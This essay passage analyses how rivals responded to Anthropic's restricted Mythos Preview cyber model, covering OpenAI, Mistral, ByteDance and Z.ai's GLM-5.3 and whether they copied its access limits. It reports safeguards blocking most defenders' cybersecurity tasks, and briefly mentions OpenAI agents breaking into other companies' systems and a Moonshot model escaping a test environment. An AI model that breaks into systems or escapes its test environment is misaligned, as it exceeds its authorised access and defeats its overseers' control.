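Defenders without access to Mythos had to use public models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. On one test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt every time, according to The Hacker News. Even for members with Defense Access, the lowest of the three vetted tiers, they blocked 46 of the 50. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The tasks may have been mostly offensive, in which case the safeguards would block a smaller share of defenders' work.

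For defenders outside Glasswing, the arrival of GLM-5.3 was partly good news. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes it as a potentially cheaper way for companies to look for hidden flaws in their own systems. Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. A hospital supplier without access to Glasswing can now search its code for flaws without Anthropic's approval, but so can anyone who wants to attack it.

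### Did the announcement spur rivals?

If the charge that warnings fulfil themselves is right, the announcement of Mythos Preview should have caused other developers to build something like it. Dates help to test this, because a company needs months to train a frontier model. (Rivals had slightly more notice than the official date suggests, since a leak had revealed the model's existence on 26 March.)

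| Date in 2026 | What the rival did | Was the effort already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | Almost certainly |
| By early May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matches Mythos Preview on a UK government test | Almost certainly |
| After European banks fail to get access | France's Mistral AI starts work on its own model | Apparently not this project |
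| 7 August | Reports appear that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, plans a model near Mythos's size | Unknown |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Probably, though perhaps not its focus on security |
| By early September | Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights | As above |

OpenAI could not have trained a new model in the week between Anthropic's announcement and the launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber. At most, the announcement affected when OpenAI launched the model and how the company described it. The same is true of GPT-5.5. Axios reported on 7 May that GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. One run is too small a difference to separate the models, although Mythos Preview was well ahead on a harder test of exploits. OpenAI had evidently been developing similar capabilities for months.

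Mistral is the clearest case of a restriction that created a competitor. It began developing its own model because European banks lacked access to Mythos. A bank that can't buy the best tool has a reason to pay someone else to make one, and Mistral already had the staff and technology. The cause was Anthropic's refusal of access rather than its warning, since Mistral would have had fewer customers to win if Anthropic had announced the same danger but given European banks access.

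Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank in April. The New York Times reported that American officials were almost certain the Chinese government had approved the request, while the Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the request and denied any government link. The episode shows that somebody in China wanted access soon after the announcement, but not that the refusal changed what any Chinese company built.

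The ByteDance report is weak evidence either way. The Financial Times compared the planned model's size with estimates of Mythos's, but that comparison doesn't show why ByteDance chose that size. The company might have wanted an enormous model for its consumer products anyway.

GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Its version number suggests that it continued a series Z.ai was already developing, and in Anthropic's experience hacking skill comes with general improvements in coding. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, while doing worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. That pattern would fit an extra effort by Z.ai to improve the model at finding flaws. The company also advertised the model much as Anthropic had, citing 2,436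 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. The four months between the two announcements were long enough to change the later stages of training, though probably not to plan and build a frontier model from scratch.

So the announcement may well have turned Z.ai's attention to security without being the reason it had a strong model. The company's records could settle the question. A jump in its spending on security training after 7 April would support the critics, as would hacking scores that suddenly began to rise faster than its general coding scores. A February plan with the same targets would count heavily against them. The same test would work for ByteDance.

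In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first one with open weights took about three. One company is not "many", so the forecast may still prove right, but anyone who had planned on six safe months got only about half that. This weakens the view that only Anthropic's warnings made the danger real, because rivals were already close behind.

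None of this tests the deeper charge that companies race because each expects the others to. Anthropic withheld a model but kept building stronger ones, which counts as building in the two-developer game. Its rivals therefore had no new reason to think they could safely stop.

### Did rivals copy the restrictions?

Z.ai copied some of the caution as well as the capability. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, and said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Moonshot decided in October to filter cyberattack material out of the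 training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another sign that Chinese developers of open models had begun to take misuse seriously.

It's difficult to say how much of this Anthropic inspired. Z.ai's launch closely resembled Glasswing, giving trusted partners access first and offering a long list of old flaws as proof. But a limited launch is also good publicity, and by August developers had reasons for caution unrelated to Mythos. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems in July, and outside researchers had reported that one of Moonshot's models escaped a test environment. Anthropic's influence on OpenAI is just as hard to judge. OpenAI introduced vetted access soon after Anthropic did, but it kept its standard models public and limited the launch of GPT-5.6 only after the White House asked.

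Z.ai's restraint was also brief. It published the weights at most about three weeks after announcing the model, and its screening could not cover copies of them. Patches took two weeks on average, so if a maintainer had learned of a serious flaw on the day of the announcement, users would have had about a week to install the fix before the release.
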